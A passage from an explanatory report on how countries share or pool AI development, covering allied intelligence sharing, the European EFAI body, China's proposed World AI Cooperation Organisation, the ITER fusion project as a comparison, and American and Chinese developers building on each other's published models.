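| NATO's Maven system | NATO's operational headquarters | Use of one system | Palantir's methods and code |

The closest sharing is among countries that already trusted one another with secrets. Australia, Britain and the United States had exchanged intelligence for decades before they exchanged AI models. EFAI's members share a market, a court and a budget, so they could use an existing legal form instead of negotiating a treaty. Britain and Canada have strong AI researchers and fit the blueprint's description of bridge powers, but neither is a founder of EFAI. CFG had recommended bringing in British, Canadian and Swiss partners.

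The United States shares AI with allies in military projects that it leads or supplies, but it has not offered to pool its frontier models. Countries without frontier models are more willing to pool civilian research. Countries divided similarly over aviation at the 1944 Chicago conference.

The US and Chinese governments are not publicly known to be building an AI system together. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai, but as a forum for governance and for spreading the technology rather than a joint laboratory. Rivals do build together in other fields. China, Russia, the United States, the EU, India, Japan and South Korea are constructing ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, and each member has a right to the knowledge the project produces. But fusion power is probably decades from earning money, and ITER is many years late,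 so no member risks falling behind its rivals in the near term by sharing what it knows.

American and Chinese developers build on each other's published AI work, separately and without any agreement between their governments. Abecassis and colleagues note that American start-ups increasingly use Chinese open-weight models. Chinese developers have learned from published American research and from the model weights Meta released.
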